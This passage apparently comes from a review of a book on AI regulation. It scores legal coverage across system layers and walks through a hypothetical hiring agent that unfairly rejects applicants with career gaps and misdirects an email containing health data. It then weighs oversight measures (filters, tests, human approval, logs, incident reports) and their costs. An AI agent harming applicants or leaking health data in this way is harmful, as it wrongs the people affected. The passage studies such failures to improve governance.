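| Memory | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent (delegated authority) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
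| Feedback and retraining | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The book calls a system "compliant yet ungoverned" at a layer if the company has satisfied every rule that applies, no rule imposes a duty specific to that layer, and a harm could start there that the rules would neither prevent nor record. For example, an agent may order a test for a patient whose refusal of further testing is recorded in the notes. If the AI Act applied to that clinic, a deployer who could stop the system would satisfy the Act, which would leave open whether the system should order tests at all.

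The scores are the book's own judgements, and some of the comparisons are uneven. India's column includes its data-protection law, while the EU's leaves out the GDPR, whose right to erasure would presumably raise the score for memory. The book concludes that regimes cover the early layers much better than the later ones, with averages of 1.9 for the first four and 1.0 for the rest. There are exceptions, since feedback averages 1.7 and retrieval only 1.2. But the finding about the agent layer is hard to dispute, because that layer's only two points come from voluntary documents. US coverage may be even thinner than the book suggests. The book mentions Colorado's disclosure duty as a possible constraint on scheduling, but Colorado's act exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees.

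By the same test, the hiring agent's email is a little better governed. No AI rule specifically addresses how an agent chooses a recipient, but the GDPR requires the firm to protect the data and would probably require it to report the mistake.

### Chaining units

Because each unit misses something, a company or regulator can use several in sequence, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The staffing firm could begin by asking what the agent is for and what it can read, send or change. Its use in recruitment is a warning sign, and so is its access to both medical messages and outgoing email. A filter based only on training compute would not have flagged this agent.

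An agent that raises either concern then gets a more expensive test. The firm could take 2,000 past applications that experienced recruiters have judged and run the agent on them twice, with and without web search. About 100 of the applications would come from qualified applicants with gaps. The agent would reject about ten of these applicants without search and 30 with it, so the test would reveal the problem and trace it to the search.

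Testing would probably still miss the email, so the firm also needs conditions on the deployment. It could require a person to approve any message that contains health information. If 2% of applicants mention their health and each approval takes two minutes, the 800 approvals would take about 27 hours a year. An attentive reviewer could stop many kinds of misdirected message, including ones nobody had predicted.

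The firm can use logs to check whether these measures are enough. The logs should link each action to its run, and each run to the model version, the instructions and the applicant's result. In an average month the agent would reject about 65% of the 333 applicants with gaps and 55% of the others. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the firm would have reason to review the rejections, though only the review could establish that they were wrong. If the firm fixed the fault after one month, the agent would have wrongly rejected about 33 extra people instead of 400.

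Incident reports should then lead to changes in the earlier steps. After the email, the firm could add clients with similar names to its tests and block messages to companies where the person has not applied. Other firms could make the same changes if they learned of the case. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information the AI Act already requires, partly because no single company can observe how different companies' agents interact.

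Reed and colleagues find a similar cycle in existing regulation: identify risks, add safeguards, monitor for failures, and correct them. They doubt that it works well for agents, because an agent's actions are hard to predict and a single breach reveals little about what it will do next. This objection applies more to the email than to the rejections, which form a steady pattern when counted. Having a reviewer approve sensitive messages partly answers it, because the reviewer doesn't need to know in advance how the agent will go wrong.

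A chain can also fail at its first step, because an agent that the filter misses is never tested. If the filter selects 90% of harmful agents and the test exposes 80% of those, together they find only 72%. Basic logs and easily applied limits on permissions should therefore cover even the agents that the filter does not select.

### What the chain costs

Using several units means some duties overlap. The firm may owe a rejected applicant in Germany explanations under both the GDPR and the AI Act, while an applicant in Colorado gets a different one within 30 days. Some laws reduce this duplication. Colorado lets a lender's federal credit notice count towards the state's requirements if it contains the necessary information. The EU lets a single body assess a medical device under both device law and the AI Act, but neither arrangement helps a staffing firm.

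Information can also get lost when one group hands over to another. If the firm's engineers switch the agent to a newer model, the old test results no longer describe it, but the firm's recruiters may not know about the switch. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, but this doesn't help if nobody counts as the developer.

Small firms pay more per applicant because much of the cost is fixed. If tests, logs and legal advice cost €60,000 a year, this firm pays €1.50 per applicant, while an agency with 1,000 applicants pays €60. Even finding out which rules apply can be expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 appliedAI Initiative study in which experts could not clearly assign nearly 40% of 106 AI uses to a risk class under the draft AI Act.

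The AI Act lightens some duties for the smallest companies and gives small and medium-sized ones priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test systems under supervision. Exempting small firms would be harder to justify, because an applicant loses as much from a wrongful rejection by a small agency as by a large one. Shared testing would be fairer. If 50 agencies used the same agent with the same tools, a €50,000 test would cost each €1,000, though each agency would still have to check its own permissions and client list.
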